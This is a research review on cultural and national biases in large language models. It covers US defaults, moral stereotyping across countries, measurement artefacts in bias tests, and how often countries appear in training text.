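In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026), the psychologists Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari compared models' estimates of people's moral values with people's own survey answers. The survey covered six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. In it, 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements from one to five (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The researchers adjusted the results to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. Models estimated how the average person in each country would answer.

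The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the US, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Errors in opposite directions can reverse the order of countries, whereas compression only brings them closer together. For instance, if Moroccans express slightly more moral concern than Americans, a model with these errors would rank Morocco below the US.

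The team tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, along with versions of Llama and Gemini Pro, so the results may not hold for current models. Within that generation, the pattern persisted when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and prompted the models in the local languages. It also appeared with a different questionnaire on values such as bravery and family loyalty, covering 63 countries.

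Atari told Dolan that the models may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. This fits the exposure account, since people there can publish more freely, but those countries are also rich and Western. Atari also thinks post-training contributes, because developers try to make chatbots' answers acceptable.

The study is less direct evidence about social norms than the 90-society comparison because it measures what people value. Two people who both value purity may still disagree about whether couples should kiss in a park. The countries may also differ in how people use rating scales. If Nigerians tend to choose higher numbers than Americans whatever the statement, a model's estimates of Nigerians' answers could be too low even if it represents their values accurately. Because the main survey was online, its respondents may also be more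 educated and internationally connected than their compatriots.

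## What models assume when no country is named

People who ask a chatbot for advice often leave out where they live, so the answer depends on what the model assumes. In the 90-society comparison, the models' ratings of everyday behaviour when no country was named were closest to their own estimates for the United States or, in Claude's case, Australia. Most other evidence about defaults concerns laws, facts and units of measurement, which are easier to score than norms because each country usually has one correct answer.

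### Advice that assumes the wrong country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a CanadianSME report that accountants had to correct AI-generated advice during the 2026 tax season because it applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. Such errors are easy to miss. American homeowners, for example, can often deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income, but Canadians generally can't do so for the home they live in. If a chatbot says the interest is deductible without naming the country, a Canadian may not realize that the answer describes US rules. Wang and Suresh don't say whether the taxpayers had mentioned Canada, so some of the errors may have had a cause other than a missing country.

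To test which country's rules models assume by default, researchers gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin. An annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers mainly relied on. When the models received no further instructions, about 72 per cent of their answers to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5 per cent of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of answers to Mandarin prompts.

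The language of the prompt affected which country's rules a model used more than the developer's location did. When told to give a single answer, Chinese models used US rules for English prompts even more often than American models did (81 against 70 per cent), and American models almost never used US rules for Chinese prompts. Someone writing in English from Toronto may therefore get US rules, and someone writing in Chinese from Chicago may get China's. The developer's region may matter more for values. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models favour "Autonomy" and Chinese models "Harmony".

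A wrong default about manners can mislead people in the same way, and may be even harder to notice because there is no official rule to check it against.

### How often the US answer appears in other languages

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still assume the US when people ask questions in languages other than English. They used 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, the emergency phone number and the date of the constitution. Translators put the questions into 12 languages and supplied the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country, 2,156 answers in all. The researchers gave 32 models the questions with no other instructions, and another model identified which of the translators' answers each response contained.

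They measured US bias as

B_US = P_obs − P_exp.

P_obs is the share of responses that include the US answer. P_exp is the share of correct local answers that match the US one. For example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the US, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right. The researchers calculated the score for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results. The US answer appeared in 50 per cent of responses, compared with an expected 26 per cent, which gives an average bias of 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

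The table shows the ways in which the US answer or a comparison with the US entered the responses, apart from coincidental matches.

| What the model did | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Added the US answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for "my" country code, it listed Korea, the US and Japan | 17.5% |
| Chose the local answer that matches the US | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gave 911, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain | 8.7% |
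| Replaced the local answer with the US one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gave the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Explained the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, it added English for comparison | 1.4% |

The most common type is one of the least harmful, because the Korean user still gets the right code. Replacing the local answer is much more likely to mislead people, and it happened in about one response in 15.

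The overall score probably exaggerates how often models assume that the user is American. The expected share is based on one answer per response, so a model can raise its score by listing more countries. The scoring also counted only local and US answers, so it can't show whether models add the US more often than other foreign countries. In the Korean example, it counted the American code but not the Japanese one.

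The study found that models had more US bias after they were tuned to follow instructions, but they also gave more answers per question. The two increases had a correlation of 0.95. Tuning may have strengthened the US default, or it may have taught models to give longer lists that often include the US.

The researchers also named the country in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico". Among models that were right more than 70 per cent of the time, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64). They may still make fewer of these errors in total. For example, if one model gives the US answer in 10 of its 100 errors and a more accurate model does so in 5 of its 20, the share rises from 10 to 25 per cent while the number halves.

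Most of the questions are about laws, public institutions and language, so the results don't measure social norms directly. A few questions come close, such as the one about how people usually greet each other on the phone. US bias varied by topic, from 0.30 for questions about the state and country to 0.05 for the three questions classed as law.

### Countries that share a language

A question in Spanish could come from Spain, Mexico or Honduras. To find out which countries models favour within a language, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated a regional bias for each country c:

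B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c).

P_obs(c) is country c's share of all matches between a model's answers and the correct answers for countries that use the language. P_exp(c) is the share expected from the dataset. A score above 1 means the model favours the country's answers, and a score below 1 means it under-represents them. In Spanish, models favoured the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

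Countries with more speakers of the language tended to score higher. The score rose with the logarithm of the number of speakers, so a tenfold increase added about 0.19, whether from 1 million to 10 million or from 10 million to 100 million. This curve accounted for 41 per cent of the variation between countries (R² = 0.41), compared with 14 per cent for a straight line, in which every extra million speakers adds the same amount.

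Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute the logarithmic pattern to how models are trained, but part of it may come from how the score is calculated. The test has only two countries for Chinese, China and Singapore. If each has an expected share of about half, China's score can't go much above 2, even if every answer is right for China and wrong for Singapore. China has hundreds of times as many Chinese speakers as Singapore, but its score can't grow in proportion. A straight line fits badly when the largest countries' scores are capped in this way.

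The link with population is only indirect evidence for the exposure explanation, because the researchers didn't count how often each country appears in training text. Larger populations tend to write more and to have more written about them, but internet access, wealth and publishing also affect how much text a country produces. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers, far more than Belgium, yet models underrepresent its answers. Population explains less than half of the variation.

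Favouring large countries can be a sensible guess. Someone who asks a question in Portuguese is more likely to live in Brazil than in Portugal, so a model that assumes Brazil will be right more often. Users in Portugal still get the wrong answer, but the model may give the right one if they name their country.

### When models know more than they use

If models have learned the local answer but don't give it by default, a small hint about the user's country should correct this. Veselovsky and colleagues asked models questions that each offered an American answer and a local one, for example from Turkey or Russia. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was 35 percentage points more accurate when an English prompt included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" than when only the prompt's language hinted at the country. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the gap was 22 points.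 The largest gap was 68 points, for the multilingual model Aya in Bengali.

How much the country's name helped depended on the type of question. These are the results for the smaller Gemma model:

| Type of question | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Which city the user probably lives in | 43% | 100% |
| Which name the user probably has | 61% | 91% |
| AI-written questions on food, traditions and laws | 56% | 79% |
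| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 86% |

A model told "I live in Turkey" can easily infer whether the user lives in Chicago or Istanbul. On CulturalBench, where the country's name reveals less of the answer, the gap was only 11 points. The largest gaps therefore overstate how much knowledge of customs the models were failing to use. Without context, GPT-4o also declined to answer 64 per cent of the city questions and 32 per cent of the name questions, which is reasonable when a question has no clear answer.

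The researchers then replaced the sentence about the user's country with a single word from the local culture, such as the name of a dish or a currency. The gap shrank sharply for every model and language. The name of a dish contains no information about how people celebrate a festival, so the result supports the elicitation explanation. But because the other option was always American, the word may sometimes have helped a model reject that option even if it hadn't learned the local custom.

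Stating the country made the writing more uniform and more stereotyped, but the size of the effect varied between models. Across 24 writing tasks, the average similarity of the texts rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma model, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged the stereotyping by comparing the texts in pairs. The researchers didn't ask readers from the countries concerned, so it is unclear whether those readers would agree.

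Miao and colleagues provide stronger evidence for elicitation because they tested separately whether a model can work out the user's country from clues in a conversation and whether it answers in that country's units. In their test, the user asks about a picture, such as the temperature on a thermometer, and the model should answer a French user in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit. People who had lived in the relevant countries chose the right unit or currency 91 per cent of the time.

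Across 3,672 conversations about units and prices, models with no clues to the user's country got 30 to 60 per cent of the units right by guessing. After one clue, they could name the country about 80 per cent of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. This happened even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. The bigger models largely closed the gap between naming the country and choosing its units, but only when the prompt told them to work out the user's background first.

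This instruction adds no information about the user or about units, so the improvement must come from better use of what the model has already learned. The same approach may not work for norms. Units are standardised and widely documented, but a model may never have learned who pays for a birthday dinner in a particular country.

A model's defaults don't always point to the same country. With no clues about the user's country, the 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen guessed that the user was American 94 per cent of the time, yet it mostly answered in metric units. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always gave prices in dollars. Asking a model to guess where the user lives is therefore a poor way to find out which conventions or norms it will apply.

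### Norms in films from four countries

*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) studied norms directly. It used English Wikipedia's plot summaries of 20 films each from the US, China, India and Iran. OpenAI's GPT-4o and people from each country then wrote rules based on the plots, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married.

Other people from the same countries rated GPT-4's rules about as accurate as the human ones, though slightly less accurate for China, but less specific to the country. A model can get such ratings by giving rules that people accept almost everywhere. Telling GPT-4 to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already showed where the films were set.

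To find the model's default, the researchers had it rate rules from all four countries on a five-point scale. It rated each rule 30 times with no country named and 30 times from the perspective of each country. They compared the default ratings with those for each country using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The default was closest to the model's American ratings (0.12), followed by its Iranian (0.20), Indian (0.24) and Chinese ones (0.33).

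These figures compare GPT-4's default answers with its imitations of people from each country, which can be inaccurate. For the rule "It is bad to work all of the time", GPT-4's default answer was to strongly agree, and Chinese annotators agreed moderately. But when GPT-4 answered as a Chinese person, its most likely response was to disagree, so its default was closer to the annotators' answers than its imitation was. If GPT-4 exaggerates other differences too, 0.33 may overstate the distance between its default and Chinese norms.

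The example can't show how common such exaggeration is, because the researchers looked for it among rules that annotators had called stereotypical or that contradicted a stereotype. Many of the annotators lived in English-speaking countries, so their views may differ from those of people in China, India or Iran.

### Why models choose Japan

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) found that models often choose Japan when they are free to pick any country, whereas a US default would suggest American examples. The researchers wrote 1,320 questions on subjects from food to politics, such as "What values shape family life?", and translated them into 24 languages. They prompted the model to choose a place and answer briefly.

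Between 43 and 78 per cent of each of the eight models' answers named countries where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the US for two, and the two tied for the eighth. English questions produced about 27 mentions of Japan per 100 answers, compared with 31 for all the countries where English is an official language combined.

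The overall count favours Japan because it excludes countries that use the language of the question. Mentions of the US are therefore left out of all answers to English questions, while Japan is left out only when the question is in Japanese. Omitting both languages gives a fairer comparison, with 10,368 mentions of Japan and 8,782 of the US in the published figures. Each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages, and Japan's higher total comes largely from answers in Chinese and Russian. Japan is therefore about as prominent as the US, which is still surprising if models simply default to the West.

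However, a model may choose Japan to illustrate a question about culture and still default to American norms when someone asks how to behave at a dinner party. The results also varied by topic, with the US ahead of Japan in geography and the economy. They show that the country a model favours depends on the task, and they are consistent with evidence such as *Entangled in Representations* (2025), which traces a bias towards Western cultures inside models.

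The preference for Japan and the US seems to grow during post-training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models' answers to English questions before and after this stage. Afterwards, the models mentioned more countries in most cases, but their choices were more heavily concentrated on the US and Japan. In the OLMo family, whose developers also release versions from partway through training, most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of good answers.

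Part of this shift may come from the prompts, since the untuned models had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question. The researchers didn't examine the fine-tuning examples. These may mention Japan unusually often, or they may teach models to give safe, familiar answers, which would strengthen a preference that was already there.

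## Whether the test itself creates the bias

A flawed test can create a false difference between two countries if a model knows their norms equally well but the questions about one are harder. It can also hide a real difference, for example by accepting the same answer for every country. Or it can add noise, which makes every result less certain without favouring any country.

### Shortcuts and leaked questions

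Winograd schemas should require background knowledge, but models can sometimes solve them without it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* gives the example of a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A model can correctly choose the racecar without understanding the sentence, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. The rules for writing schemas exclude such sentences, but test makers can't easily enforce the rules, because the strength of a word association depends on which texts they search.

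A model may also have seen the test before. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that 58.2 per cent of the original Winograd schemas appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and about 30 per cent in The Pile, another such collection. To test whether models still do well when the wording is new, they took the validation set of WinoGrande, a larger test in the same style, removed 82 faulty sentences and paraphrased the rest so that the blank comes at the end. They also paraphrased 100 of the original Winograd sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the ten main models; guessing would score 50.

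| Model | WinoGrande | WinoGrande, paraphrased | Winograd | Winograd, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |

All ten models did worse on the paraphrases. To test whether memorisation was responsible, the researchers used two older model families with public training text, LLaMA 1 and Pythia. LLaMA 1's training text contained 22 of the WinoGrande sentences, but the models weren't significantly better on those 22. Pythia's contained none, yet its scores also fell. Memorisation therefore can't be the main reason for the drop on WinoGrande. It may explain more of the larger drop on the original schemas, which have leaked far more widely.

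The scoring method also changed. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues compared how probable the rest of the sentence was after each option. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, which may favour short or common words. They think the new method measures understanding better, but changing it along with the wording makes it hard to say how much of the drop comes from the wording.

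Leakage can create a false difference between languages. Artkaew's Thai test is a translation of the schemas that leaked in English, so GPT-4 may have memorised many of the English sentences but not the new Thai ones. This could explain some of the gap between its English and Thai scores. The Estonian test used WinoGrande, which has leaked much less, and the commercial models scored almost the same in English and Estonian. The two tests used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

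An answer key can also contain an unnoticed local assumption. In one of the original Winograd schemas, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader must decide whether "he" is Bob or Charlie when "he" is described as hurt or as ungrateful. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* points out that this may not work where college is nearly free. If translators keep the original answer, the test hides any difference in how people in the original and target countries would read the sentence.

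Even a model that solves these tests fairly may not do as well on ordinary text. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, compared language models with specialised pronoun-resolution systems on 11 datasets. The language models did better on Winograd-style sentences, but a specialised system did better on some pronouns from real texts. A bias that researchers have measured only in invented sentences may likewise be weaker or stronger in the text people give to models.

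### How one extra sentence changes the pronoun

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested whether gender stereotypes in pronoun choices persist when a sentence has some context. They used 360 sentences from *WinoPron*. In one, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that ___ "had completed the repair", and the model has to choose "he" or "she" to refer to the mechanic.

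The researchers then added an opening sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" car will be ready in the morning. "Her" refers to the customer and doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender, but all five models became more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic. A masculine pronoun in the opening sentence had a weaker effect in most models, and unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had less effect than either pronoun.

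Without the extra sentence, four of the five models chose "she" more often for roles that people rate as more feminine. With it, this correlation remained significant only for Llama 3.1 8B, and only after a masculine pronoun. The order in which the prompt listed "he" and "she" also mattered. Without the extra sentence, this order generally predicted the answer better than the stereotype did.

Stereotypes may still influence a model when another cue is stronger. If a model nearly always repeats the previous pronoun, its answers vary too little to correlate with anything. But the researchers found that in 19 to 52 per cent of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the earlier pronoun affected the choice in ways that repetition couldn't explain. They conclude that no general correction would recover a fixed underlying bias in those cases.

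The study used only English and included no human participants, so people might show some of the same effects. The models were also fairly small, with at most about 20 billion parameters. The study did not compare countries, but a strong cue of this kind could hide a real difference between countries by outweighing the effect of a country's name. It could also create a false difference if one country's prompts contained more feminine pronouns than another's. If the surrounding text is the same for every country, as in a careful template test, the cue is more likely to weaken differences than to create them.

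### Naming a group that writers usually leave unnamed

Many bias tests use a template and change only the name of the group. But naming the group may be normal for some groups and unusual for others. People in a mostly white society rarely write "a white cartoonist", because readers assume the cartoonist is white. Researchers call this reporting bias, the tendency to mention what is unusual and omit what seems obvious.

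Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, found a result that this could explain. They trained versions of three model families to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and then inserted different ethnic groups into the same templates. One template describes a cartoonist as a person who draws cartoons or comics, which is neutral whatever the group. They measured each group's gap as

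d_M(X) = M(X) − M̄,

where M(X) is the error rate for sentences about group X and M̄ is the average over all groups. Most of the models wrongly labelled sentences about white people as negative more often than average. In some of the tests, the gap was similar to the one for African Americans.

Taken at face value, this would mean that the models are biased against white people. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the templates are responsible, because the word "white" makes an ordinary sentence unusual. They didn't test this explanation, for example by counting such phrases in the training text. They cite earlier work in which texts written by the large models GPT-3 and Gopher were generally less positive when the prompt included the word "white" than when it mentioned no ethnicity.

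The study concerns ethnic groups, but the same problem could affect countries. American writers probably write "a wedding" more often than "an American wedding". If a prompt names the US, the model may draw on unusual text, such as guides for foreigners, whereas if the prompt names no country, the model may draw on ordinary American writing. This could create a false difference between the US and countries that English-language writers usually name. It could also hide an American default by making the model's answers for "the United States" less like its answers when the prompt names no country. This effect wasn't strong enough to hide the American default that most models showed in the 90-society study.

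### Whose judgements count as correct

A test of norms needs an answer key, and the key reflects the views of the people who wrote it. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured this for Social Chemistry, a dataset of judgements about whether everyday acts are acceptable. The dataset's original annotators were largely white American women. The researchers selected 300 examples, favouring controversial ones such as "telling a woman what to do". They asked 612 volunteers from around the world to rate them on a website where people join studies to learn about themselves. For each group of countries, they averaged the ratings and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels and with GPT-4's answers.

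| Where the raters had lived longest | Number of ratings | Correlation with dataset | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

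Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and GPT-4 match people in English-speaking countries best. But the match is almost as close for the Confucian and Baltic groups, so the difference isn't simply between the West and everyone else.

The unequal numbers of ratings may also exaggerate the gaps. People in English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per example, while Latin Americans gave fewer than one on average. A single rating is much noisier than an average of 28, and noise lowers a correlation. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. The agreement among Latin American raters was 0.33, where 1 is perfect. If each of their scores rests on one rating with that reliability, their correlation with the dataset rises from 0.45 to 0.45/√0.33, or about 0.78. The correlation for English-speaking countries hardly changes, at about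 0.77.

This calculation is rough. Some examples must have had more than one Latin American rating, which would bring the corrected figure closer to 0.7. For African and Islamic countries, the same correction gives an impossible value above 1. The samples are therefore too small to show how far the dataset is from the norms of these groups, and noise alone could have created much of the apparent difference.

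The volunteers from different countries may also be more alike than the general populations of those countries, since they all found an English-language research website and chose to take part. That would hide real differences between countries.

If researchers use one group's judgements as the answer key for everyone, a model that has learned another country's norms will lose marks for it. Tests with separate labels for each country, such as those by Huang and Yang and by Elsetohy and colleagues, avoid this problem. SNIC does not avoid it, and its human participants often disagreed with its answer key.

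### Separating language skill from local knowledge

To separate weak language skills from missing local knowledge, *The Masked Advantage* uses item-response modelling, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)),

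where b is the question's difficulty and θ is the model's ability. If the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Each model has four abilities, because the study estimates θ separately for general and local questions, and for English and the local language.

Ability is used instead of accuracy because the same difference in ability can produce very different gaps in accuracy. Suppose a model's ability on general questions is 1.5 in English and 0.7 in the local language. On an easy question with difficulty −2, it answers correctly 97 per cent of the time in English and 94 per cent in the local language. On a harder question with difficulty 1, the figures are 62 and 43 per cent. The gap in accuracy grows from about 3 points to about 20, although the model's ability in each language has not changed.

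Now add the model's results on questions about local culture:

| Type of question | Ability in English | Ability in local language | Local minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Local culture | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

On local questions, the model does slightly worse in the local language, so English looks like the better choice. But its weakness in the language should have cost it 0.8, and it lost only 0.1. The study calls the difference the KnowledgeGap:

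KnowledgeGap = −0.1 − (−0.8) = +0.7.

A positive value suggests that the local language gives the model better access to local knowledge, and that poor language skills conceal this advantage.

The researchers applied the method to about 80 models and 13 languages. On general questions, the models they report in detail always did better in English, by an average of 0.79. The difference was larger for Telugu and Nepali (1.22) than for a group of widely used languages that includes Chinese and French (0.54). On local questions, the results were mixed. But the KnowledgeGap was positive for 98 per cent of model-language pairs, and had no clear link to the amount of digital text in a language.

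The near-universal result may partly reflect the direction of translation. The general questions come from a test that others had translated from English, while the researchers took the local questions from local exams and had them translated into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language scores on general questions and the English scores on local ones. Both effects raise the KnowledgeGap, even if the model's knowledge is equally accessible in both languages. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions, but even a good translation can lose a familiar name or phrase that would have helped the model recall the answer. Questions that leaked into the training data would have the same effect, since a model is more likely to have seen the original than a translation.

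The questions test cultural knowledge, including history and law, rather than norms specifically, but the results suggest that a test can create a false country difference if researchers ask only in the local language. For example, GPT-4 scored lower in Hindi than in English on questions about India, so its Hindi score is poor evidence that it knew little about India.

### Answer order and forced choice

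Many studies give a model a multiple-choice survey and compare its answers with those of different populations. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models this way on 25 questions from a US census survey. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A". When the researchers averaged over different answer orders to remove this effect, models that had only been pretrained gave each answer nearly equal probability. Instruction tuning made the answers vary more between questions, but they were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

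A model can seem to resemble a country just because its answers are evenly spread. Suppose that 50 per cent of people in country A agree with a statement and 90 per cent do in country B. A model that chooses at random agrees half the time, so it matches A perfectly and looks biased against B, although it has learned nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in several surveys, models appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. The census scores for occupations had a similar problem, because a model could get a respectable score by giving the same answer for every job.

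The same thing can happen when the prompt names a country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that on almost every value, models gave similar answers for all countries, near the middle of the scale. A country whose people also score near the middle will then seem well represented. The researchers therefore adjusted their measure for this tendency instead of relying on the distance between the models' answers and the survey results.

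*Randomness, Not Representation* tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries. It reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with a number instead of the text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A study that used only one format could therefore place a model closer to the wrong country.

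One study re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model ranked the 11 countries unequally. With a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time, and all the countries scored exactly 0.50. Forced choice may have created the ranking, but the neutral option may also hide a real tendency, because post-training can teach a model to give the safe answer. The forced ranking shows which way the model leans when it has to choose, but not whether it leans that way in ordinary use.

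Small changes in a prompt's tone can also affect the results. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* used ten survey questions to place models on a two-dimensional map of countries' values. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, but another by only 0.11. Two of the 12 models couldn't be placed because they refused to answer questions on subjects such as homosexuality, abortion or national pride. Such refusals remove some of the questions on which countries differ most.

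All ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, where Western countries cluster. The researchers cite the Chinese models among them as a reason to doubt that training text explains the tilt. But they asked every question in English, and Chinese models also learn from English text, so the result doesn't rule out training exposure.

Their measure of noise is also easy to misread because it divides the variation in each model's answers by the spread between models rather than the spread between countries. If all the models have a similar Western tilt, the spread between them is small and the ratio rises.

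Other studies found more stable results. In *GYROval* (2026), Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two reasonable courses of action. Changing the model's assigned role, the topic or similar factors shifted the scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), results from different prompts and option orders were also highly correlated. These findings are compatible with large format effects, because a correlation or a ranking stays the same if every score moves by the same amount.

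In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3 per cent on average, relative to their mean, but changed their decisions in scenarios by only 2.5 per cent. This suggests that asking models what to do in a concrete situation, such as a dinner party, may be more reliable than asking them about abstract values, though the study didn't test etiquette.

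Noise also doesn't explain every mismatch between models and people. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that reordering the options substantially changed all six models' choices, but no order made them similar to people's choices. When the models were asked how much to tip in a restaurant, naming Japan lowered the tip only slightly, although people there consider tipping rude. Answer order can't cause that error, which resembles the compression in the 90-society study.

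### Which earlier findings hold up

The test probably didn't cause the compression in the 90-society study, since Eriksson and colleagues found it with every prompt they checked. Random noise doesn't explain it either, because noise would spread the estimates for different countries further apart. The models also weren't just choosing the middle of the scale, because they exaggerated the differences between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour within each society. The amount of compression is less certain, since it changed with the language of the prompt.

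The evidence also supports an American default as a general tendency for English prompts. It appears in numerical ratings of everyday behaviour and in free-form answers about laws and institutions, neither of which depends on the order of answer options. Its size is much less certain, and *Location Not Found* showed how the scoring of long answers can inflate the measured effect. The multiple-choice food questions are weaker evidence on their own, because the models were old and may have favoured some options for reasons unrelated to countries.

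The possibility that the test itself creates the bias weakens the evidence from pronoun tests the most. These tests still show that models associate jobs with genders, but a single sentence can override that association, and most of the tests don't compare countries. The four-country survey by Kazemi and colleagues is stronger evidence because it includes local people's answers for comparison.

The models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries were too high for Western countries and too low for several others. This may be another case of compression rather than a separate stereotype about non-Western morality. A model that gave every country the same answer would produce this pattern if people in Western countries reported less moral concern than average. Comparing the models' ranking of countries with the survey's would help distinguish the two explanations.

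## Counts of how often countries appear in training text

If uneven training exposure causes normative bias, models should do better on countries that appear more often in their training text. Most evidence so far relies on stand-ins for exposure, such as a country's level of development or how many people speak its language. Some researchers have instead counted words in the training text. They studied foods, clothing, names and facts, so their results can show how exposure affects what a model knows about a country, but not directly how it affects the model's norms.

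### How researchers count

Most companies keep their training text secret, but the developers of the OLMo models publish theirs, so researchers can index it and count how often any phrase occurs.

The simplest measure is the number of times a country is mentioned. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts the names of 215 countries and territories in the text used to train OLMo-2. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. These totals combine the counts for different names for the same country, such as "U.S.A." and "the United States". But some country names, such as "Turkey" and "Jordan", can also refer to other things. *LMEnt* (2025) allows more precise counts because it provides a training corpus with labels showing which person, place or thing each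 mention refers to.

Researchers can also count co-occurrences, such as how often "Japan" and "kimono" appear in the same document. These counts better reflect what a model could learn about Japan than counts of "Japan" alone. Researchers then correlate the counts with the model's answers, usually using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

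A model can answer many questions about frequently mentioned countries correctly even if it has learned little about them. Chan and colleagues tested this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Larger countries tend to get more mentions (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country will often be right. It would correctly choose China over Luxembourg, but wrongly choose France over Brazil.

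Models do seem to start by picking the more frequent name. The researchers used 18 versions of the task, which also covered subjects such as films and famous people. In the earliest available version of the largest OLMo-2 model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. With more training, the model learned to make many of the comparisons correctly. In the small models that the researchers trained themselves, the reliance on frequency weakened but never disappeared.

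### Foods and clothing from 110 cultures

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced OLMo-7B's statements about cultures back to its training text. They had the model complete sentences about food and clothing, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures, nearly all of them countries, and got 2,370 different foods and 1,002 items of clothing.

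For each item and culture, the researchers first looked for training documents that link the two. They compared how often a document mentions the culture with how often it mentions all other cultures:

d = log₂(n_C / (n_other + ε)).

Here n_C is the number of mentions of the culture, n_other is the number of mentions of other cultures, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If d is at least 0, the document mentions the culture at least as often as all the others combined. Such a document counts as a link between the item and the culture if the two appear within 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each other, which is the most text the model processes at once. If d is between −1 and 0, the two must appear within two sentences of each other.

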